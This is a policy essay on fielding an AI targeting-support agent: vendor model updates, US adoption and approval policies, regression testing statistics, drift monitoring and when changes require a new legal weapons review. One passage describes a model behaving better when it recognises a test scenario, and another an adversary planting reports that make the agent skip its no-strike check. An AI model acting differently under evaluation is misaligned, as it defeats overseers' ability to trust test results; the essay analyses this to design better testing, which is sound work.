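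Both sides ended up accepting that a model in a government cloud stays the same until someone replaces it, and for a military owner that technical point matters more than who wins. The majority's point about training also matters, because a vendor that trains a model to refuse certain requests exercises a kind of design-time control, and the refusals remain in the model after the vendor has lost all access to it.

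The dispute also forced model changes unrelated to vendor updates. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Litigation later blocked part of the ban, but Mondaq still gave 30 September as the Department's deadline to end all activity with Anthropic. A headquarters that had built its agent on Claude Gov would have had to switch to another vendor's model by a date its own government set, and every finding tied to the old model would have lapsed.

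### The 30-day target and the approval rule

Two US policies from 2026 affect when the military gets new models. The Department of War (2026) set the faster pace in a strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It directs the Department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for forces to have the latest models "within 30 days of public release". Meeting this deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so vendors that can't will be less competitive for contracts.

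The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because policy, not statute, requires US weapons reviews, the board could in principle waive them, although the strategy doesn't mention them. A waiver would not change what international law allows a commander to attack.

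President Trump signed the second policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a system the forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the rule as a ban on "kill switches", with contract termination as the last resort. The memorandum also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

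NSPM-11 restricts what a vendor is able to do, which is stricter than requiring a promise. A vendor that hosts a model can always change it, even if a contract forbids the change. On a strict reading, then, the targeting agent could not run on the vendor's own service. On a looser reading, a contract clause is enough, since clauses come first among the means the memorandum lists. The looser reading seems more likely, but it leaves the headquarters dependent on the vendor's compliance.

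The memorandum doesn't define a material modification either. Replacing the model would surely count. Anthropic's rewrite of its serving code in August 2025 is a harder case, because its engineers thought the change was safe. If the vendor decides what is material, it will leave out changes whose effects it failed to foresee. Retiring an old version is also a hard case, because it prevents the version's use. A vendor that gives 60 days' notice might satisfy the requirement of federal knowledge without having federal approval.

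The federal government could also approve a new version without the approval of the people responsible for the agent. An office in Washington could accept it for the whole Department without knowing that one headquarters had a finding tied to the old version.

### Whether both policies can be met

The Department can often meet the 30-day target and still control when each system changes, because the target concerns its ability to deploy a new model and doesn't order every user to switch. The Department could put the new version on its cloud within 30 days, leave the old one running beside it, and move each system after its own tests. A staff officer who drafts letters might switch on the first day and the targeting agent in the third month. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make advanced models available "without delay", but it also requires testing and evaluation of the systems they adopt.

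The policies do conflict when the old version disappears before the tests end, or when all users share one service with a single current model. The strategy also says more broadly that the Department can't work with models that are "months or years old", so an officer who keeps an agent pinned for a year would have to explain why.

There are good reasons to update quickly. Suppose the old model mistakes 3 civilian lorries in 100 for military ones and the new model mistakes 1. If a headquarters' agent examines 1,000 civilian lorries a month, its officers receive 20 extra false nominations for every month the headquarters waits. Delay can also leave a known security weakness open. The strategy also claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it offers no evidence that this is true in general. The balance depends on the use, because a poor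 draft of a letter wastes only a few minutes, while a false nomination could endanger civilians.

The earlier wait for GPT-4 shows what the strategy's supporters want to avoid. OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Some 14 months later, in May 2024, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put a version on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, which still had to accredit it. OpenAI released GPT-4o within a week of the report, so analysts with top-secret work were about to start using GPT-4 just as the public was moving to a newer model. However, Microsoft described the isolated copy as static, so testers would at least have had a fixed system to examine.

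One reason to delay updates is that Xu and Wu found losses in each new version. A short wait also lets the public find faults first. For example, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update soon enough that a force with a 30-day deadline to adopt it could have avoided it. But faults in serving software can take longer to surface, as Anthropic's did, and the public won't discover that a model has become worse at spotting field hospitals in radar reports. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed.

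For the targeting agent, the sensible compromise is to start testing early and decide when to switch based on the results. The 30-day target runs from public release, and a vendor can give trusted customers access before then. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Astra before its release. If the Department received a model 45 days before release, it could test it for 75 days and still meet the target.

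### Contract terms that make re-testing possible

Neither policy includes a clause that would produce this schedule. In January the Department ordered standard wording for its AI contracts within 180 days, but that wording guarantees "any lawful use" of a model and leaves the vendor free to change the model. NSPM-11 calls for clauses but doesn't include their text. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance on buying AI suggests that contractors notify civilian agencies before adding new AI features to a service, but it doesn't apply to national security systems.

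The targeting agent's owner would need five terms. The periods are illustrative.

| Term | What the contract would require | Nearest published practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days before a new version replaces the old one, and 24 hours after an emergency security fix | Anthropic's 60 days for retirements |
| Description of changes | A list covering weights, built-in instructions, filters and serving software, whether or not the vendor thinks a change matters | OpenAI's voluntary account of what changed in Astra |
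| Test access | The new version on the same cloud and with the same filters as in service, 45 days before release | The Department's tests of each Claude Gov model |
| Retention | The old version stays available for 180 days after the headquarters switches | Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, without a right to use them |
| Return on demand | The old version back in service within a day of a request | The January strategy and NSPM-11 contain no such right |

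The retention period for the old version should start when the headquarters switches to the new one, not when the vendor releases it. If the vendor keeps the old version for 90 days after release and the headquarters switches on day 75, the headquarters has only 15 days to find a fault and go back.

When the owner returns to an old model, the serving software should also go back, or the owner gets a combination that nobody tested. If the new model wrote a month of mistaken conclusions into the agent's notes, the old model will read them and may act on them. The headquarters should therefore restore the notes from a copy made before the update and add back only the observations recorded since.

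The description of changes is the hardest term to get right. The clause shouldn't let the vendor decide which changes matter, since OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update. But if the vendor had to report every change, a service that changes its software daily would send a notice every day, and the staff would stop reading them. A machine-readable log for routine changes, with a separate message for any new model, filter or instruction, would be easier to use. Vendors will also resist revealing how they train their models. The owner doesn't need those details if it has test access, because it needs to know only that something changed and what the agent now does.

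Terminating the contract is a poor remedy when a vendor fails to give notice of a change. NSPM-11 reserves termination for companies with a repeated pattern of bad conduct, and ending the contract would force a model change, which the owner wanted to control. A deduction from the vendor's fee and an automatic right to the old version would help the headquarters more.

Allied forces have less protection. NSPM-11 requires the US government's approval, so a vendor could comply and still change a model without warning a British or Dutch headquarters that uses it. Buchan's point that a purchasing state must do its own review also applies to updates, and a state can't review a change it hasn't heard about. The UK Ministry of Defence has its own rule on reviewing changes, but that rule doesn't bind an American vendor. A smaller buyer could ask for the same notices that the US Department receives,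 or join with other buyers to negotiate them. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can still run an open model on its own network, which lets it decide when the model changes but means accepting a weaker one.

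## Testing whether behaviour has changed, before and after fielding

Suppose the contract works as intended, and the headquarters receives a new version of the model 45 days before its public release while the old one keeps running. The staff have to find out whether the targeting agent still behaves as the approval assumed. They can do this with a regression test, which checks whether the new configuration is worse than the old one in any way. Testers choose the properties the approval relied on, measure how much the old configuration varies by itself, run both configurations on the same scenarios, compare the results, and trace the cause of any difference.

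### Choosing what to test

The properties to test should come from the review file, because scores on a public benchmark can improve while a property the lawyers relied on gets worse. For each finding in the approval, testers need something they can count and a threshold for the smallest worsening that would matter. The entries below are invented.

| Finding in the approval | What testers count | Worsening that matters |
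|---|---|---|
| The agent consults the no-strike list before each form | Runs that submit a form without an earlier lookup of the same coordinates | From 1% to 2% |
| The agent tells military vehicles from civilian ones | Civilian lorries that it labels as military | From 1% to 1.5% |
| The agent nominates only on two independent reports | Forms whose two reports repeat one original | From 3% to 5% |

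The gate repeats the no-strike lookup, but the agent's own lookup still matters because its result affects which sites the agent pursues. The reviewers and the commander should set the last column before anyone sees results. Otherwise, the people who want the new model will be tempted to accept whatever loss the results show.

### Variation between identical runs

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so a stable average does not mean that results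 on individual test points are stable.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, control program and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the combinations at temperature 0 varied about as much as the others. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. One model solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5 per cent on all of five attempts. If reviewers approved the targeting agent because it consults the no-strike list every time, they need to know in what share of test cases it does so on every attempt.

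The variation can also be larger than the difference that testers are looking for. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 on average, but identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they compared three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. A larger model from the same family was clearly better over 52 runs with each of three agents, but the smaller model still did better in 28 per cent of comparisons of single runs.

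Testers of the targeting agent should first compare two batches of runs on the old configuration. If those batches differ by ten failures, a ten-failure gap between the old and new configurations means little. This comparison also checks the test equipment, because a large gap between identical configurations suggests that something in the test changed.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

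The rule of thumb applied earlier to 2,000 clean runs comes from a short formula. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes all 300 test scenarios, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If just 50 of those scenarios involve a field hospital, testers can conclude with the same confidence only that its failure rate in field-hospital scenarios is below about 6 per cent.

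Detecting a change takes more scenarios. Suppose the old version misses the no-strike lookup in 1 per cent of runs (p₁), and testers want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise to 2 per cent (p₂). They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has become worse. The usual approximation for the number of scenarios per version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

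The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With the agent's figures, n = 6.18 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 scenarios for each version.

With 200 scenarios, testers would expect about 2 missed lookups from the old version and 4 from the new one. In about 27 per cent of such tests, the new version would by chance show no more misses than the old one, despite missing twice as many in the long run. If the counts came out at exactly 2 and 4, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in miss rate would run from the new version being 1.4 percentage points better to 3.4 points worse.

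Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail, and inconclusive, the last for when there are too few runs to decide. Two misses against four would be inconclusive. The headquarters could then run more scenarios or keep the old version, but it shouldn't record a pass.

Running both versions on the same scenarios makes a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose that in 1,800 scenarios the old version misses 18 lookups and the new one 36, and that both miss 10 of the same ones. The versions then differ in 34 scenarios, and the new one does worse in 26 of them. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do worse in 26 or more of those 34 about once in 700 tests. If testers compared only the totals, they would put the chance of a gap at least that large at about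 one in 150.

Repeating a scenario helps measure variation, but it doesn't replace new scenarios. Suppose testers run 90 sites 20 times each, and outcomes at the same site have a correlation of 0.3. Using the same correction as for runs that share a memory, these 1,800 runs give about as much information as 270 runs on different sites (1,800 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3)).

Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 1,800 scenarios on two versions would cost $18,000 to $54,000. A sequential test can reduce this cost by updating the evidence after every run and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. If the old rate is known to be 1 per cent, each missed lookup doubles the odds that the new rate is 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.01), and each correct run multiplies them by about 0.99 (0.98 ÷ 0.99). With the same error rates as before, the test stops in favour of 2 per cent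 when the odds reach 16, and in favour of 1 per cent when they fall to 0.21. About 154 correct runs in a row from the start would be enough to accept the new version. On average, the test would take roughly 430 to 490 runs, compared with about 800 for a fixed-length test against the same known rate.

Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs in his experiments by 78 per cent, but he built the tool he was evaluating. His 7,605 runs cost $227, about 3 cents each, so they were much simpler than the expensive runs he warns about. The reduction could be quite different for a long military task.

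Testing many properties creates another problem. If testers check twenty properties, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A headquarters that rejected every version with any alarm would turn away most harmless updates. Testers could divide the 5 per cent false-alarm rate equally among the twenty tests, so that each has a rate of 0.25 per cent. The constant 1.645 then becomes 2.807, and the number of scenarios per version rises to about 3,900. They could also retest any property that raised an alarm on 1,800 fresh scenarios, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5 per cent. But a real rise would then have to raise an alarm in both tests, and the chance of detecting it falls from 80 to 64 per cent.

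### Checking the whole sequence of actions

An agent can behave unacceptably and still produce a correct nomination form. Suppose it finds a radar site, submits an accurate form, and only then consults the no-strike list. A test that checks only the form would pass this run, even though the agent did not follow the sequence of steps that the reviewers relied on. Richard and colleagues argue that judging only final answers also misses the use of wrong tools or inputs, and irreversible side effects.

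For the no-strike rule, testers can write an ordinary program that checks the action log of every run. A run passes only if the log shows that, after the last change to the coordinates and before submitting the form, the agent looked up those coordinates and got a result. The check doesn't depend on how the agent words its reasoning, so the same check works on the old and new models.

Small losses at each step also add up. Suppose a nomination takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently, and one failure spoils the run:

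0.99^20 = 82%, but 0.98^20 = 67%

About 100 scenarios per version are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 82 to 67 per cent, so whole runs can reveal a general decline with relatively little testing, but they don't show which step became worse. Real agents recover from some of their mistakes, so the true fall would probably be smaller.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer formulas for consistency. Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Nine successes in ten give 0.64, and five in ten give 0. Ten failures in ten give 1, so an agent that always mistakes the same clinic for a barracks is fully consistent by this measure. To compare sequences, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run into another, divide by the length of the longer run, and subtract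 the result from 1. If the normal sequence is search, map, lookup, form, a run without the lookup is one edit away and scores 0.75, while a run with an extra search scores 0.80. Because these scores are so close, the formula can help testers find unusual runs but can't replace the explicit rule about the lookup.

Rule-breaking needs its own count because it can raise other scores. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. Similarly, a new model that skips lookups might produce more forms per hour and look like an improvement. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose, so a newer model's better accuracy isn't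 a good reason to skip these checks.

### Replaying logged runs to find a cause

Once testers find a difference, they need to know what produced it. To replay a run, they first save everything that entered and left the model, including the request, retrieved passages, tool results and stored notes. They then repeat the run and feed in the saved results instead of querying live systems. Because both versions of the model receive the same material, a change in a map service can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

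Replay becomes less reliable once the two versions behave differently. If the new model searches for something the old one never searched for, the log contains no result for that search. Testers can run the new search on the dated copy of the document store from the reviewed configuration. They can't do the same for a camera, because nobody recorded what it would have seen if the agent had pointed it elsewhere. Richard and colleagues stress that a faithful replay shows testers can reproduce the recorded run, which is weaker evidence about the system in the field. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes current testing tools as giving limited support for any of this.

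To find the cause, testers can change one component at a time. If both the model and the map tool are new, they should also run the old model with the new tool and the new model with the old tool. Misses might rise only when both are new, in which case neither component alone is the cause. Such combined effects are common enough to look for. In the flight-delay study, for example, switching to the larger model improved one agent's results more than twice as much as it improved the other two agents' results.

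A log records which documents and notes were in the model's input when its behaviour changed, but not which of them caused the change. For stored notes, testers can remove or alter one at a time, repeat the run, and compare the results with a run on an empty memory. Richard and colleagues cite experiments that used this method to trace an agent's tendencies to its accumulated memory.

### What model-based graders get wrong

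Some properties, such as whether the agent weighed two contradictory reports sensibly, are too vague for a simple program to check, and few headquarters have enough analysts to read thousands of runs. Testers therefore often give a second language model a written marking scheme and ask it to grade each run. Rabanser and colleagues use such a grader to detect when an agent breaks a constraint.

According to Richard and colleagues, graders that gather their own evidence have approached human reliability on software tasks. But in the first expert-marked benchmark of such graders, none did well on every type of task. Verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the marking scheme without changing its meaning. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. A new model that gives more persuasive reasoning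 could therefore get better marks for the same conduct.

Even an accurate grader measures rare failures poorly. Suppose a grader catches 95 per cent of faulty runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If 1 per cent of 1,000 runs are faulty, it flags about 59 runs, of which only 9 or 10 are faulty. If the true rate doubles to 2 per cent, the flagged share rises only from 5.9 to 6.8 per cent. Detecting this doubling would take about 9,100 scenarios per version, compared with 1,800 for an error-free check.

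This calculation assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both versions. A grader might score one model's style more leniently, which would create or hide a difference however many scenarios testers ran. Testers can check for this by having analysts mark a random sample of runs from each version, including runs the grader passed. Richard and colleagues consider graders better suited to exploring results and choosing runs for closer reading than to certifying a system, and that seems right for the targeting agent.

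### Monitoring the agent in service

Because the agent's notes and documents keep changing after the switch, the headquarters also needs to watch for behavioural drift, a change over time in what the system does, whether or not anyone declared a change to it. The headquarters can seldom count wrong nominations, because it may never learn whether a building was civilian, but it can count tool calls, searches and lookups per form, and rejections by the gate and by officers, and it can track the mix of sites nominated.

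The simplest monitor compares one week's count with a baseline. Suppose the gate normally rejects 2 per cent of 300 forms a week. The expected count is 6, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 (the square root of 300 × 0.02 × 0.98). An alarm set three standard deviations above the expected count goes off at 14 rejections. If the true rate doubled to 4 per cent, a typical week would have 12 rejections, and the alarm would go off in only about one week in three. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. A monthly count would be more sensitive to a small lasting change, but staff would wait longer for the first result.

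Other monitors compare the whole pattern of behaviour. Richard and colleagues describe MI9, a framework that measures changes in agents' tool use partly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For baseline shares p and current shares q, with m as their average, the divergence is:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

It is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The table applies it to two invented weeks.

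| Share of tool calls | Baseline | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Sensor tasking | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No-strike lookup | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Nomination form | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Divergence from baseline | | 0.017 | 0.014 |

In week A, bad weather grounded the aircraft, so the agent asked for fewer sensor images and used the map more. In week B, at least four forms in ten had no lookup of their own. The divergence is higher for week A, even though that week's change was harmless, so the headquarters should also monitor lookups per form.

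Some monitors continually update their baseline to follow ordinary changes in the work, but slow drift can then go unnoticed. If the share of nominations that rest on a single feed rises by one percentage point a week, no week looks much different from the one before, but after a year the share is about 50 points higher. Comparing behaviour with a second, fixed baseline from the time of the review would reveal this.

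Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system with the certified model, settings and starting memory, and occasionally giving it a sample of live requests. If the fielded agent's answers increasingly differ from its twin's, the accumulated memory is a likely reason. With a hosted model, a fault in the vendor's serving software would affect both copies equally, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Running a fixed set of test cases every day and comparing the results with stored past ones would be more likely to catch it.

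### Telling drift from a proper response

A change in behaviour may be what the commander wants. If air-defence vehicles rise from 25 to 60 per cent of the agent's nominations in a fortnight, the enemy may have moved from fixed sites to mobile launchers, as recent reports claim. Or the agent may have stopped looking at radar sites because it wrote a mistaken note that every one in the district is a decoy.

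Testers can replay the same requests with and without the new reports, and with and without the agent's notes. The invented figures show the share of vehicle nominations under each explanation.

| What the replayed agent receives | If the reports caused the shift | If the notes caused it |
|---|---|---|
| New reports and notes | 60% | 60% |
| New reports, no notes | 58% | 26% |
| Notes, no new reports | 27% | 59% |
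| Neither | 25% | 25% |

The test works only if testers can separate the agent's notes from the reports. If the agent copied the new reports into its notes, the notes alone will reproduce the shift and look like the cause. Testers could separate the two if the notes had sources and dates, but Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems seldom record them.

Even a clear result shows only what the agent responded to. An adversary may have planted the reports, or the agent may have given them too much weight. An intelligence officer still has to judge whether the reports justify the shift and whether the approved use covers vehicles.

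### What testing cannot settle

The sample-size formulas assume that test scenarios resemble the work the agent will do, but a headquarters may have only a few dozen real cases whose true answers it knows. Staff can write more or vary existing ones, but these will reflect what the staff thought to include. In the flight-delay study, the finished programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code when the researchers scored them on flights from the following year. A new war, with new equipment and new ways of hiding it, would probably differ more from the test cases than one year's flights differ from the next year's.

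An adversary who adapts also undermines the failure rate, because the agent's 1 per cent figure describes scenarios drawn in a certain way. If he finds one wording in a planted report that makes the agent skip the lookup, he can use it every time, and the failure rate on those reports could approach 100 per cent. In a guidebook on developmental testing, DoD (2025), the US Department of War under its earlier name, recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests using attackers' methods to search for failures, with each result guiding the choice of the next test. When a system keeps learning in service, regression tests should cover both kinds of performance. Even if such a search finds weaknesses, it can't show that none remain. "Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components, according to slides on the guidebook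 by CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, as the UK's AI Security Institute warned about GPT-6 Astra. That warning isn't evidence of how often a military agent would recognise an exercise, but an example shows the possible effect on a regression test. Suppose the new version misses the lookup in 2 per cent of real cases, recognises half of the test scenarios, and never misses a lookup in those. The test would show a miss rate of 1 per cent, the same as the old version's. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

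Running the new version in the background of real work reduces this problem. The new version receives the same live requests as the old one, but its forms go to the testers instead of the officer. The requests are real, so little in them could reveal a test. The agent's sensor requests would still need simulated answers, which might reveal it. At 300 forms a week, 1,800 cases would take six weeks, and those weeks might include very few cases involving hospitals. The headquarters would still need written scenarios for the rare cases that matter most.

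### What defence test bodies require for generative models

The US DoD (2024) issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems in December. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and doesn't apply to generative AI, the kind of model inside the targeting agent. DoD promised to update it when test procedures for such models mature. For the systems it covers, the manual requires a plan for monitoring changes that may need more tests, and criteria for testing after fielding. Test organisations must automate regression tests as far as possible, detect shifts in the data promptly, and support a return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

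DoD's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing discusses generative AI but describes the testing of such models as "still in its infancy". Its guidance is not binding. Its strongest warning for the targeting agent's testers is that machine-learning systems may fail at scattered points within their normal conditions, not only at the edges. Good results on two similar scenarios therefore don't guarantee a good result on one between them. In September, DoD (2025) published a separate guidebook on autonomous systems.

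*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out an approach from the Pentagon's AI office in which any declaration of assurance depends on continued upkeep, including revalidation periodically or after particular events. It deliberately leaves many details to developers, so it gives no sample sizes or pass marks. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, tries to fill part of this gap by surveying the factors that testers of military language-model systems should vary.

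The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies to propose software that would test models continuously, including when they act as agents and when they are under attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. *Agentic Warfare*, a paper from Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, says the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also calls for a new framework for testing and overseeing models. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, records that in March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. The recommendation behind that plan is about involving testers earlier and doesn't specifically address generative AI.

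The targeting agent's owner doesn't have to wait for these revisions, since the manual's exclusion doesn't prevent a headquarters from adopting the manual's requirements for monitoring, regression tests and a return to earlier versions. The headquarters would have to add its own checks on sequences of actions and stored notes, because detecting a shift in incoming data wouldn't reveal that the agent had skipped a lookup.

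## Deciding which changes require a new legal review

When tests show that the targeting agent has changed, the headquarters still has to decide whether the lawyers must review it again. Test results only partly settle this. A new model version might do as well as the old one on every finding in the approval. A commander who sends each officer ten times as many forms may remove one of the grounds for that approval without changing the software.

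A re-review repeats all or part of the legal review of a system that a state has already approved. A change trigger is a rule that determines which changes require new tests or a re-review. Law and policy already contain several triggers, but their drafters mostly had in mind weapons that change only when somebody orders the change and signs off on it.

### The rules on modified systems

Article 36 requires legal review of "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". It doesn't mention modification, and the treaty doesn't define "new". On the narrowest reading, a state reviews the targeting agent once, at purchase, and later model versions count as maintenance. On the widest, every note the agent writes to its memory creates a new means of warfare.

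Lawand's 2006 guide for the ICRC is closer to the wide reading. It extends the review to an existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", and to a weapon modified after passing a review, with no threshold for the size of the modification. It also covers an unchanged weapon if its owner joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. The UK rule that any change in use or capability leads to further review is similarly broad.

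The United States has separate rules for lawyers, senior officials and testers. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the lawyers' rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Directive 2311.01, on the Pentagon's law-of-war programme, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under an Army regulation, the original legal opinion also stops being valid if soldiers alter a system already in service and the alteration makes a substantial difference to its intended use or expected effects. This wording fits the targeting agent poorly because the vendor, not soldiers, makes many of the changes.

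The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, adds a senior review for many autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the version falls outside the approval.

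The directive's requirement for a legal review has no such threshold and covers any intended "modification". On paper, then, a change too small to need another senior review still needs a legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, but that waiver doesn't cover the legal review.

Testers have the broadest duty. After a weapon's initial operational tests, they must run appropriate tests on any further change to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. They also look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the system's status, such as "searching" or "locked on" for a missile. A new state requires its own tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

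Listing operating states would work for part of the targeting agent. Its control program might have five: idle, searching, checking the no-strike list, drafting a form, and waiting for the officer. Engineers can list which of the 20 possible moves between these states the program allows, so they would see if an update let it go from searching to drafting without the no-strike check. But the agent's memory has too many states to list. A file of only 100 possible notes, each either present or absent, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and any session could put the agent in one that nobody has tested.

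| Rule | Which changes count | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Those that make a weapon, means or method "new" | Legal review |
| ICRC guide | Altered function; any modification after an earlier review | Legal review |
| UK practice | Any change in use or capability | Further legal review |
| US Directive 2311.01 | Any modification | Legal review |
| US Army regulation | Substantial change of intended use or anticipated effects | Old opinion lapses; new legal review |
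| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Substantial difference in one of five features, outside the old approval | Two new senior approvals |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after initial operational tests | Tests of critical safety features |

The Pentagon may soon replace the rules in the last two rows. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, although it may have finished one without releasing it. Until it publishes one, the 2023 text is the one to work from.

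International texts give little guidance on which changes require a new legal review. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement from 2023 that the United States initiated and dozens of other states have endorsed, says states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that military AI that learns or updates continuously keeps its critical safety features from degrading. This is close to the Pentagon's wording for testers, and it doesn't call for a new legal review. States have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in July, they still disagreed about how to define such weapons.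 They seem unlikely to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review before they settle that definition.

### Whether the targeting agent needs a legal review at all

These triggers apply only if the system was subject to review in the first place. Buchan would include the targeting agent in reviews because it directly affects a force's offensive capability. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has also argued that Article 36 should cover AI decision-support systems, even though they are not themselves weapons.

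The American text points the other way, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising targets, but only when a weapon system uses autonomy to do this. The targeting agent does similar work but has no weapon. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan operations and propose courses of action would fall. It adds that autonomy may end up mainly in the network that connects weapons, which would make any policy that looks at one weapon system at a time harder to apply. In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 version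 has no specific rules for such recommendations when they come from software outside a weapon system.

Practical arguments also support a narrow reading. Maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all influence attacks, and a state that reviewed every one of them would leave its lawyers little time to review weapons. The officer must follow the law on each nomination whatever the software proposes, and can ask a legal adviser about a difficult case.

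But the officer's check reduces the harm from a worse agent without eliminating it. If a new model raises the number of false nominations from 10 to 30, officers who catch 60 per cent of them will approve 12 by mistake instead of 4. A review confined to the missile that later hits the lorry would find nothing wrong, because the missile works as it always did. For software that picks out particular objects to attack, this argument for review seems stronger than the arguments against.

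In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn that a legalistic approach to whether something is "new", or a "weapon", may make reviews less useful. They favour Damian Copeland's functional approach, in which reviewers identify what a system does, ask whether international law regulates those functions, and assess whether the system can comply. The law of war has detailed rules on choosing targets but none on forecasting weather, so the targeting agent would get a review and the weather forecast wouldn't. A state can adopt this approach as policy without deciding whether the treaty obliges it to.

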